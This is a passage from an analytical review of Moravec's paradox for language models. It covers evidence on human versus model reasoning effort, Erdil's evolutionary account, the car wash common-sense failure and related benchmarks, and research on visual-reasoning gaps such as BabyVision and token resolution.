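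Hu and Wang (2026) found in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that problems that took people longer also drew longer chains of thought from models. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 between types. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC took the most. The 0.97 correlation is based on only seven points, one for each type of problem. The 0.57 correlation is based on many more problems, and means that human time accounts for about a third of the variation in the length of the chain of thought within a type.

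Vankov and colleagues objected that models write long chains of thought even for 2 + 2, which suggests wordiness more than effort. Hu questioned whether the written steps reflect the computation that produces the answer. Dujmović compared the finding to a similarity in how birds and cars behave, which would not show that they work in the same way. De Varda and colleagues answered that they were claiming a similarity in which problems take people and models more effort, not in the mechanism.

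Hu and Wang then tested the wordiness objection. They gave two open models six of the seven types of problem (leaving out ARC) and looked closely at arithmetic. A model that was merely wordy would not be expected to write more for sums that people find slightly harder. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder version, for example when a sum had three numbers instead of two. Carrying a digit reliably slows people down when the sum is in numerals but not when it is in words, and the larger model showed the same difference. These results answer the wordiness objection fairly well but do not address Dujmović's.

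Smaller studies have found similar results. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, found that the reasoning effort of three leading models predicted how long people took to make decisions about online posts. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, extended the result to problems that require finding the best explanation for some facts, and found that people and models tended to make similar errors. The relationship is regular enough that *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates a task's difficulty from models' performance and uses that estimate to predict how long people will need.

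All these problems involve reasoning, and the studies show that the paradox does not generally hold for such problems, contrary to Rickard's suggestion that it holds "even within reasoning tasks". There may still be particular questions that nearly everyone answers at once and that strong models get wrong, but they would be exceptions and would need their own explanation.

### Evolution as the explanation

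We still need to explain why AI is so much worse at perception and movement than at mathematics. Moravec attributed the gap to evolutionary age. He wrote that animals have been improving their senses and movements for something like a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. If natural selection has had ten thousand times as long to work on a skill, engineers should expect to find that skill harder to match.

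Erdil thinks this captures something important but is incomplete, because some skills that evolved long ago are easy for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He begins his own account, which he calls speculative, by asking what evolution could have built into the brain.

The brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons. Treating each one as a parameter in a neural network and storing its strength in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four bases, which takes two bits to record, so the genome contains about 750 megabytes. Erdil's figure of 400 megabytes is too low, but the correction doesn't affect the argument, because the description of the brain is still more than 100,000 times too large to fit in the genome.

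Erdil concludes that evolution cannot have set the strength of each connection in the brain. It can only have shaped more general things, like the brain's layout, the way it learns and some basic instincts. The rest must come from learning during a person's life, so the right comparison for training an AI model is one human lifetime, not the whole history of evolution.

A human lifetime involves a modest amount of computation. Erdil assumes that each connection in the brain does about one multiplication and addition every time it fires, and that it fires between 1 and 100 times a second. This gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, about as many as a single high-end AI chip performs. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so the total is 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Erdil judged that the leading AI systems of 2024 already used more computation than this, and far more data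 than a person takes in. They would have been superhuman if they had also been as good at learning as people are, so he infers that the brain has better methods, at least for some things.

On his account, the methods should be best where selection was strong and had a long time to work. Seeing a predator and running from it meets both conditions. He argues that communication was old but not very valuable, because being good at it is little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it. General reasoning was valuable but too recent. So the methods should be best for perception and movement, the skills Moravec started from.

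The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, and this is the strongest part of the argument. But a short set of instructions can produce a large, useful structure if that structure is regular enough, and a foal, whose genome is about the same size as ours, can walk within hours of birth. Evolution may therefore have built in more than a way of learning. The estimate of lifetime computation also depends on how much computation a connection performs when it fires. If it performs much more than one multiplication, part of what looks like a better method is just more computation.

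The argument that AI has more data, so the brain must have better methods, is also doubtful for particular skills. AI systems of 2024 had far more text than anyone could read, but no robot had anything like a child's experience of handling cloth. A machine that folds shirts badly might lack either the brain's methods or enough practice. Erdil allows for this elsewhere, since he expects a task to be automated sooner if AI systems can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. But if differences in data can help cause the gap between people and AI, we can't infer the strength of evolution's methods from that gap alone.

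Narayanan has a different objection. He agrees that reasoning is recent and builds on what animal brains learned to do earlier, but suggests that for this very reason there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the rest. As a claim about research mathematics, this has fared badly, because models can now prove new theorems while remaining poor at much of what animals do. (A defender could say that they absorbed some of the rest from human writing.)

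### Small differences between people as a signal

Erdil's account suggests a way to guess which skills evolution has worked on most. If a skill was vital for a very long time, selection should have removed most of the harmful variation, so people should differ little in it. For instance, nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's. Erdil proposes that the larger the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the sooner AI should take over the task.

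Readers of the essay disagreed about how to measure the gap. One thought the variation in physical skill is huge, and pointed to Olympic gymnasts. Another replied that the best runners finish a marathon in around two hours and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk it in about nine, a ratio of only 4.5. Giving an ordinary person 4.5 times as long to think would not let them beat a top chess player. The reply is fair, but the comparison depends heavily on the scale. We can measure running in hours, but there is no obvious way to say how many times better one person is than another at chess.

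People might also perform similarly simply because a task is too easy to separate them. Nearly every adult can add 3 and 4, and gets no better at it with practice. By Erdil's signal, this should be a heavily optimised skill that is hard for AI, but machines could do it before there were computers. Similarly, almost all adults with schooling can read a street sign, even though writing is only a few thousand years old and selection can't have done much for reading. Both tasks are easy for people and for machines, a group that Narayanan says people leave out. Erdil presents the signal as one among many and concedes that it doesn't always work well. It probably works best for telling apart skills that we already know to be complicated.

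Erdil's account does agree with METR's results in one respect. He thinks that brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so tasks that are harder for people should also be harder for AI, except where natural selection has given people a special advantage. Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI would then go together within a field, while AI's level of performance would differ greatly between fields. He wrote this before METR published either of its studies, although the same pattern would appear if the fields differed only in how much training data they offered.

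### The forecasts

In December 2024, Erdil used the account to predict what AI would automate relatively early. He listed the abstract reasoning parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, such as novels and music, and substantial parts of senior management. He expected the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to hold out longer.

He was right about mathematics, where models were producing hundreds of new results less than two years later. He was also largely right about software. By May 2026, METR had to warn that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

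But these successes are only weak evidence about the role of evolution. Mathematics and programming are recent skills in evolutionary terms, and they are also the two fields in which a computer can most easily check an answer, which RLVR requires. Someone could have made the same two forecasts without Moravec's argument, by asking where developers had checkers. To separate the explanations, we need skills that are just as recent but hard to check. AI should do well at these too, given enough data, if evolutionary age is what matters, but lag behind if checking matters more.

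METR's newest work includes some tasks of this kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some of the results appear in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The lack of an automatic check explains the lag, but evolutionary age doesn't, because natural selection can't have done much to make anyone good at designing AI tests. However, these are only two tasks, and a shortage of examples to learn from could also explain the lag.

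The broader survey of jobs gives less clear evidence. Mertens and colleagues found that models gave acceptable answers to 56% of tasks in both computing and mathematics and management, and to 57% in arts and media. If training on tasks with checkable answers had improved models mainly at computing, they should have scored higher there. However, the computing tasks were longer on average, and the models date from before the end of 2025.

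Narayanan's record is also mixed. He denied that the paradox could predict anything. The year's AI results in mathematics contradicted his doubts about open-ended reasoning, but METR's results on research that depends on judgement give those doubts some support. His co-author Sayash Kapoor told reporters that METR's results didn't surprise him. Narayanan's suggestion that the real limit on AI reasoning might be a lack of ways to check answers has held up better than his general scepticism, because it is consistent with both AI's success in mathematics and its failure at designing tests.

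He also said that he could be wrong about reasoning, that a breakthrough might come tomorrow, and that the people who think robotics will stay hard could be wrong in the same way. His precedent is computer vision. The main scientific ideas behind deep learning existed in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but they needed graphics processors to work well, and researchers only began to use these for AI around the time of the breakthrough. The progress in computer vision is hard to explain by evolutionary age alone, because recognising objects is a far older skill than speaking, yet machines became good at it about ten years before they could hold a conversation.

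## Why do models that solve hard problems miss easy ones stated in words?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether he should walk or drive, and all four told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Problems that take people more effort usually take models more effort too, so a failure like this is an exception. It is also good evidence for Rickard's suggestion that the paradox holds within reasoning, because answering the problem doesn't require perception or physical skill.

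*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, by Wunderlich for the software company Opper, reports how 53 models answered the question when each had to choose walking or driving and give a reason. On the first try, 42 chose walking. Over ten more tries, five models always chose driving, 33 never did, and 15 varied. The usual reasons for walking, such as saving fuel, would be sensible if the car didn't have to be at the car wash. Some models that chose driving also overlooked this. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and it takes energy to produce the food that replaces them. In all ten later tries it made the same argument but recommended walking.

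Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer, and 71.5% chose driving. That is well short of "nearly all", so the question is not strictly human-easy, at least for people quickly pressing one of two buttons. Wunderlich compares this figure with GPT-5's seven correct answers out of ten, but the first is a share of people and the second is a share of one model's attempts. GPT-5 gave both answers to the same question, whereas most people might well answer correctly every time.

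### How distance outweighs the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked for the source of the error by varying the distance. They used seven models whose parameters are public, which let them calculate the probability of each answer directly. They made the models answer at once, without writing any intermediate steps, and computed a score:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive).

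A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. Li and colleagues calculated the score for 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. They then repeated this for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, in all seven models the score fell with distance along nearly the same curve as the coffee score, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The car wash merely lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount k:

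s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee) − k,

where k ranged from 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model.

Suppose k is 5 and the coffee score is 8 at 50 metres and 2 at two kilometres. The car wash score is then 3 at 50 metres, or odds of about 20 to 1 for walking, and −3 at two kilometres, or the same odds for driving. The need for the car counts equally at both distances, but at 50 metres the short distance outweighs it. Six of the seven models behaved like this, and began to favour driving only somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres.

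The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. It only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (a score of 0.9), so a shift of about 2.5 was enough to make the car wash score negative. Anyone who saw only its answers would have thought it understood the problem.

Tempting details also mislead models when they answer freely. For 19 scenarios in a wider set of everyday questions, Li and colleagues wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the tempting detail. Across 14 models, accuracy rose from 70% with the strong version to 84% with the weak one.

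The distance curves describe only immediate answers, so they leave open what happens when a model reasons first.

### Removing the failure with a prompt

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the question with the distance set at 100 metres, using six prompts and running each 20 times. With the bare question, the model never recommended driving. Telling it that it was an expert adviser made no difference. Adding facts about the user, including that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, raised the success rate to 30%.

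Jo raised it to 85% with a different addition, which told the model to describe the situation, then the task, then the action that would achieve the task, and finally the result. The model described the task as being mainly about the car in all 17 successful trials and about the person in the three failures. With only 20 trials, the true rates could plausibly be from 12% to 54% for the added facts and from 62% to 97% for the four steps, but the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

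The four-step prompt contained nothing about cars, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed when it failed the bare question. This looks like a failure of performance rather than competence.

But whoever wrote the prompt did part of the reasoning by telling the model to settle what the task was before recommending anything. People who answer correctly do this unasked. The model knows the unstated facts, but arguably can't work out which ones matter. Jo relates this to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is that a system that plans actions has no principled way to tell which of the countless unstated facts are relevant.

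So a prompt is a fair test of hidden ability only to the extent that it leaves the model to solve the problem itself. After each wrong answer, Jo also asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. When the original prompt was the bare question, the model then corrected itself 95% of the time. That shows very little about hidden ability, because the follow-up question points to the mistake.

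Whether the four steps worked also depended on the rest of the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the original short prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 trials. Jo then tried a prompt of more than 60 lines from a job interview coaching product. It contained the same four steps, but the success rate was 0% with one user profile and 30% with another.

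Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its answer before its reasons. In one separate trial, the model first recommended walking, then worked through the steps, found that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. A language model produces its text in order, so steps written after the answer cannot change it. This explanation is plausible, but the two prompts also differed in length, subject and the role they gave the model, and Jo did not vary these separately. Jo also did not give Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, so the 100 successes may be due more to the new model than to the prompt.

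### When walking is the right answer

Jo's experiments, like most tests of this kind, also never include a version of the question in which walking is correct. Without one, we can't tell whether a prompt makes a model better at spotting what matters or just more inclined to say "drive".

To separate these, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. In one pair the only change is from a couch to a lamp, which matters because a person can carry a lamp. They scored each model by its selectivity:

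selectivity = P(cautious option when needed) − P(cautious option when not needed).

In the car wash case, driving is the cautious option. A model that always answered "drive" would score 100% on the usual test but have zero selectivity.

Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the cautious option when it was needed, but also chose it 18% of the time when it wasn't, which gives a selectivity of 0.82. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 92% and 31%, giving 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, and only one of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched them, with 0.88. (The raters' answers also decided which scenarios Li and colleagues kept, so the human figure is somewhat flattering.)

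The models still did worst on questions like the car wash one, in which an object has to be at the destination. The ten models averaged a 73% success rate on these, compared with 92% to 100% on questions with other kinds of hidden requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues then tried three general prompts on four models. The first asked for step-by-step thinking, the second for a list of the conditions the goal required, and the third for the steps or resources the goal involved. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. The third prompt is fairly similar to Jo's, so the result gives some reason to doubt that such prompts help a model distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

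But the results don't contradict Jo's. The four models already chose correctly in 87% to 100% of the cases where the hidden requirement applied, so the prompts had few errors to fix. And all 100 of Sonnet 4.6's successful responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, which a bias towards driving would not explain. Apparently, a good prompt can get a model to use a fact it had missed without making it better at judging when such facts matter.

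### Seeing the problem and carrying on

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call this general failure "salience bias". A prominent detail, usually a number, leads the model to start calculating and overlook a fact that makes the task impossible. They assembled 1,145 questions containing such impossibilities. In one, a student lists several exam scores and fees, then asks for advice on a plan to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise the score on an exam that has already been marked. The questions contain six numbers on average, and models did worse on those with more numbers.

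A model passed only if it pointed out the impossibility and declined to make the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%.

These scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues revised the questions until strong models, including the two best performers, got them wrong. They also did not test people. Some people would surely make mistakes too, such as helping the student draw up a timetable or overlooking the effect of a strong magnetic field on a compass when it is hidden among prices and distances.

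Sometimes a model identified the problem and went ahead anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the questions. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked only about the impossible premise, leaving out the numbers and the request. The models then answered correctly at least 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant common sense but that the framing of the task suppresses it.

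The evidence doesn't support such a general conclusion. The follow-up questions covered only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so it's not surprising that the model could mention it again. They provide no evidence about cases in which the problem never came up. Models may also go along with impossible requests less because they lack common sense than because their training rewards them for being helpful.

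*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives better evidence that models can fail to use knowledge they have. It covers models from four families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reports such failures in every family, using a separate probe to show that the model had the knowledge.

Wu and colleagues also found that prompting the models to check a task's premises before answering raised GLM-5.1's score from 26% to 57% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13% to 43%. But every question in the set has an impossible premise, so a model that objected to everything would also score well. Wu and colleagues would need matched questions with sound premises to tell whether the prompt made the models better at spotting impossible premises or just more likely to object.

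### Familiar questions and familiar answers

One explanation for why a number or a short distance has so much influence is that models are pretrained on human writing. When people write about whether to walk or drive somewhere 50 metres away, they presumably almost always favour walking. A model trained to predict such text will tend to favour walking too, unless something in the question is a strong enough cue for driving.

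In *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that the problem a model learned to solve in training continues to shape its behaviour, so the model falls back on patterns that were frequent in its training text. Autoregression here means producing text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from what came before.

The rival explanation is that models lack an ability that people have, such as picturing the scene and seeing the car still in the driveway. Both explanations predict failure on the car wash question, but they differ when a model knows a very similar question well. That knowledge should help or make no difference if the model lacks an ability, but it could make the model's answers worse if the model falls back on frequent patterns.

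Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested this with 30 well-known riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, with their thinking modes off, solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. The 100 people in the study had the opposite difficulty, solving 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones.

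Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model had memorised each riddle, by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking it to continue word for word. Greater memorisation went with 43% higher odds of solving the original riddle and 24% lower odds of solving the altered one. This is the strongest evidence for the frequency account, because a missing ability wouldn't explain why knowing the original makes the altered version harder. The test also measures familiarity independently of the errors. Without such a measure, the account could be circular, since one can always suppose that a model's wrong answers were common in its training text.

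*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) offers looser support. Tang wrote 100 short questions, five for each of 20 kinds of mistake, and tested eight models. Scores ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. The models averaged only 40% on questions like whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when your boat needs repairs, but 95% on questions about exponential growth, which people tend to misjudge. Tang suggests the models did well on exponential growth because they have seen many classic examples, such as the lily pads that double in number every day. But Tang had no human results for comparison, and five questions are too few to say much about any one kind of mistake.

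The frequency account doesn't explain everything. Li and colleagues found that all ten models chose the cautious option unnecessarily between 12% and 39% of the time. If models just gave the most common answer, they would recommend walking to a nearby car wash to buy a gift card. Training after pretraining may have made them cautious, or some may have learned from the widely shared car wash question.

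The two explanations are also compatible. A model could fall back on familiar answers because it cannot reliably check whether a question is unusual. But the missing ability, deciding when to stop and check, would then be fairly general, and the evidence gives no reason to think that each easy question requires a separate human skill.

### The newest models

People without special training did better than the leading models on SimpleBench, a test of spatial, temporal and social reasoning in words, according to its 2024 report. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google, is the largest comparison with models from late 2026. The team wrote 544 elementary prompts, about two-fifths of them in words alone and the rest with images. They chose prompts that at least one model from earlier in the year had failed, then gave each prompt six times to 18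 models, most of which came out after the team had finished writing the prompts.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly, and even the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got 68.7% right. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, typically in about a minute each. Kelly and colleagues skewed both sides of this comparison by keeping only questions that at least three of four people had solved and by selecting for questions that models had failed. Still, the best models are not generally worse than people at elementary questions.

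Models still sometimes solve the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one they were given, or accept a false premise. These errors made up 8% of wrong answers and less than 1% of all answers across the 18 models.

Kelly and colleagues emphasise reliability. They wrote each question in four similar versions, had models answer each version four times, and counted a set as reliably solved only if all 16 answers were right. The nine best models reliably solved 83% to 97% of the sets that used only words. Since nearly every model got at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every set, Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely lack the underlying ability.

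One success in 16 is a weak test, though, because one version may be easier than the others. Their own figures for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that it fails consistently on a few prompts rather than occasionally on many. It succeeded at least once in four attempts on 97.9% of prompts and every time on 97.5%, so it failed all four attempts on about 2% and had mixed results on only 0.4%. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same version. In one set about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined.

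A missing ability should make all four versions hard, and random slips should be spread evenly among them. Failures that cluster on one version suggest that something particular to it leads models astray, as the short distance does in the car wash question. (In prompts with images, the cause might just be an object that is harder to see.)

If these errors come from answering too soon, more reasoning should help, but the evidence is mixed. In Tang's study, extended thinking added only about three percentage points, and Li and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step thinking made almost no difference to selectivity. Reasoning longer about fuel and distance doesn't help a model take the car into account. The gains can be very large when the task has to be worked through in steps, as in reversing a string of letters or following an awkward rule. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4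 Carbon's thinking effort from low to high, the share of mathematical and rule-following sets that it solved reliably rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On sets that tested vision, the share rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

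## Does strong reasoning bring eyesight and physical skill with it?

Vision is easier to study than movement because researchers can give the same model a proof and a picture puzzle without building a robot. Gemini 4 Carbon gained little on visual questions from extra thinking. If other models are like it, developers could keep improving a model's reasoning and still have one that miscounts the chairs in a picture.

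### Picture puzzles for children

For *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 388 questions, each about one picture, using ideas from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They left out pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. In some questions, the solver has to find the different one among many similar figures or choose the piece that completes a pattern. In others, the solver has to trace a line through a tangle or count the blocks in a stack when some are hidden.

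Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, answered 94.1% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model at the time, scored 49.7%, compared with 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, all at their highest thinking settings. In one picture, winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described each route in words, switched lines at a crossing, and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

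The comparison with children, which attracts the most attention, rests on much less data. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to 80 children at one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, during a single lesson. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. The adults answered the full set, so their score isn't directly comparable with the children's. Some types of question also aren't strictly easy for people, since the adults got only 78% right on unfolded cubes and 80% on finding identical figures.

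In *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap using 500 multiple-choice questions. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3, while GPT-5, the best of 20 models, averaged 67.3. Three children are too few to establish what is normal for their age, but they would have to be very unusual to account for a 28-point gap. GPT-5 did worst on following lines and searching in order (48) and best on visual memory (82).

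A third comparison, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026), uses 701 questions with almost no text from primary-school examinations in Zambia and India. The best of 45 models, Gemini 3 Flash, got 78%, compared with 25% for guessing. The questions come from aptitude tests near the upper end of difficulty for 11-year-olds, so many children would miss some too. Three adults, working separately, all agreed on the answer to 94% of the questions.

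Huti and colleagues also estimated that the models' accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points when a question involved folding, 6 when it involved reflection and 5 when it involved rotation, but rose by 5 when it involved changes of size. In an earlier study that they cite, children aged 9 to 12 also did worse on tasks that required spatial transformations, scoring 55–72%, compared with 73–81% on recognising features of objects. So people and models tend to struggle with the same tasks involving pictures, as they do within software and arithmetic.

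### Bigger models, longer thinking and more training

Chen and colleagues tested several versions of Qwen3-VL, a family of open multimodal models from Alibaba. The columns below give each version's number of parameters in billions. All but the last version write out a chain of thought before answering.

| Score on BabyVision (%) | 4 | 8 | 32 | 235 | 235, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | 12.1 | 12.7 | 21.1 | 23.3 | 16.4 |
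| Following lines and paths | 14.9 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 16.9 | 15.3 |
| Spatial perception | 19.1 | 15.0 | 12.8 | 20.9 | 23.4 |
| Visual patterns | 14.4 | 15.0 | 27.5 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| All questions | 14.6 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 22.2 | 19.5 |

The largest model has almost sixty times as many parameters as the smallest but scores only 7.6 points higher. Nearly all of the improvement is in fine discrimination and patterns. On following lines and on spatial perception, the largest model scores about two points higher than the smallest, and the models in between score lower than both.

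Thinking adds 2.7 points for the largest model, or about ten questions out of 388. The gain comes almost entirely from fine discrimination, where a model can go through the candidates one by one. On spatial perception, the version without thinking does slightly better.

Chen and colleagues infer that better vision may require new architectures or training methods, not just more parameters. In KidVis, Wang and colleagues go further and describe a "Scaling Law Paradox", partly because Qwen3-VL's score fell from 38.6 at 8 billion parameters to 36.3 at 30 billion. But total parameter counts are misleading here, because the 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, while the 8-billion model uses all 8 billion. The 235-billion model uses about 22 billion per token. The comparisons are therefore only weak evidence about the effect of using more computation per answer,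 and they provide no evidence about the effect of training on more images.

The RLVR experiment comes closer to adding reasoning. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 more puzzles of the same four types and trained the 8-billion-parameter model on them for three days, with ten attempts each time a puzzle came up. The model's BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, with gains of about 6 or 7 points in three of the categories. Its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%.

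Chen and colleagues suggest that RLVR works mainly by making the written reasoning longer and better organised, which is little use for a task that is hard to put into words. Another possible reason is that the model solved some puzzles too rarely to learn from them. If it solves a certain kind of puzzle only 2% of the time, all ten attempts will fail about 82% of the time, leaving nothing to reinforce. On one type of line puzzle, the model scored zero both before and after training. A stronger starting model might have learned from the same 1,400 examples.

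The training puzzles also closely resembled the test, so the model may have learned to see these particular puzzles better. The gains show that RLVR can improve some visual skills when developers train on them directly, but not that general reasoning improves vision.

### Half a year later

In July 2026, Kimi (2026) published BabyVision scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for its own model, Kimi K3. The best score had risen from about half to nearly the adult level in six months.

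The models in July could write and run Python code to crop a picture, enlarge part of it or measure a colour. Such tools help most when the hard part is looking. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, Python doubled Fable 5's score from 23% to 46% (counting a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeded). On MMMU-Pro, which depends more on college-level knowledge, it added only about five points. Chen and colleagues had also released their questions, so developers could train on similar material. On PerceptionBench, Kimi's own test of basic visual skills, none of the five models with reported scores reached 60%.

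K3's score on BabyVision varied by over 30 points, depending largely on how the harness let it view the pictures. In *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), K3 got about 55% right with the pictures at their original size, 74% when they were enlarged first, and 81% when it could also zoom in on parts of the enlarged pictures. Kimi reports 86% with Python. The settings also differed in other ways. Still, for models of this generation at least, much of what seemed in January to be missing ability came from poor viewing conditions.

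### Where the picture gets lost

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call a verbalization bottleneck. They propose that a multimodal model converts a picture into something like a verbal description before reasoning about it, and loses whatever is hard to describe. The model would keep the fact that there is a red car on a road, but lose the exact curve of an outline or the position of a crossing. A person can compare the edge of a puzzle piece directly with the gap it must fill. On a question of this kind, Gemini wrote about shoulders, necks and flat sides, and chose the wrong piece.

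But information could go missing at several stages. An encoder turns the pixels into visual tokens, the language model then has to use those tokens, and its chain of thought, the only literally verbal stage, puts some of the result into words.

Zhan and colleagues examined the encoder of a recent Qwen model. The encoder cuts a picture into squares 16 pixels wide, processes them together, and merges each group of four into one token, so each token covers a square 32 pixels wide. They trained a simple decoder to rebuild the original squares from the tokens. It recovered coarse patterns but lost more than half of the variation in any pattern that repeated more often than about once every 42 pixels (0.77 times per token). The decoder could find only linear relationships, so some finer detail may survive in a form it could not recover. Still, swapping the light and dark bars of a fine grating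 hardly changed the final token, although it greatly changed the encoder's first-stage output.

One of their photographs shows a shoe with four white stripes. At the original size, the stripes cover two tokens and repeat about twice per token, well above the cutoff, and the model counts three. When the photograph is four times as large, they repeat about 0.51 times per token, and the model correctly counts four. (Shoes from a famous brand have three stripes, so the model may have filled in the familiar number when it could not make out the real one.)

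Zhan and colleagues enlarged each picture according to how much fine detail it contained. This alone raised BabyVision scores by 10 to 24 points in four models, without any training or tools. Enlarging a picture adds no information and only spreads the same pixels over more tokens. So Chen and colleagues were right that compression loses shape and position, but a good part of the loss happens before the model puts anything into words.

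Counting can fail at a later stage. Zhan and colleagues drew rows of between 6 and 20 clear shapes across a strip covered by ten tokens. The model almost always counted correctly when there were fewer shapes than tokens. It was right 27% of the time with ten shapes and never with twelve or more. Yet a simple classifier reading the same ten tokens gave the right number every time. The tokens contained the answer, and the language model failed to get it out. (The classifier had an easier job, since it had to tell apart only the seven numbers used in the experiment.)

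The researchers then recorded which token the language model gave the most weight to at each step of its count. The focus moved along the row by roughly one token per number. In a row of 18 shapes over 12 tokens, it reached the tenth token by the count of 15 and stayed there to the end. The model seems to count by stepping from token to token, which gives the wrong count when several objects share a token.

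Objects sharing tokens can't be the whole explanation of miscounting, though. On CountQA, a benchmark of counting questions, enlarging the pictures changed the four models' scores by −3 to +1 points, leaving them between 57% and 74%. If sharing tokens were the main problem there, enlarging the pictures should have helped, because it spreads the objects over more tokens.

A follow-up test by Chen and colleagues also gives little support to the idea that words are the obstacle. They gave image generators 280 of the questions in a form that could be answered by drawing on the picture, since people often solve a maze by tracing the route with a pencil. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18%. None of the three generators drew a correct route through a maze or correctly connected the ends of a tangled line. The test doesn't refute the verbal explanation, because these generators may understand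 pictures less well than models that answer in words.

### Looking again

Longer thinking does help a model that can look at the picture again. Zhan and colleagues let models request an enlarged view of any region, and returned it with the whole picture so the model could tell where the detail belonged. With this setup, raising the thinking effort from low to the maximum increased K3's BabyVision score from 58% to 81%, and the Qwen model's from 69% to 78%. Beger and colleagues had seen the same effect on a smaller scale with o3, whose score on pictures of grid puzzles rose with thinking time only when it could run Python.

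The product model, in which success is perception multiplied by reasoning, fits a solver that gets only one look. When the solver can choose where to look next, better reasoning improves those choices and therefore its perception. People constantly make such choices, moving their eyes several times a second and leaning closer when something is unclear, so giving a model one fixed view is not a very fair comparison with human sight.

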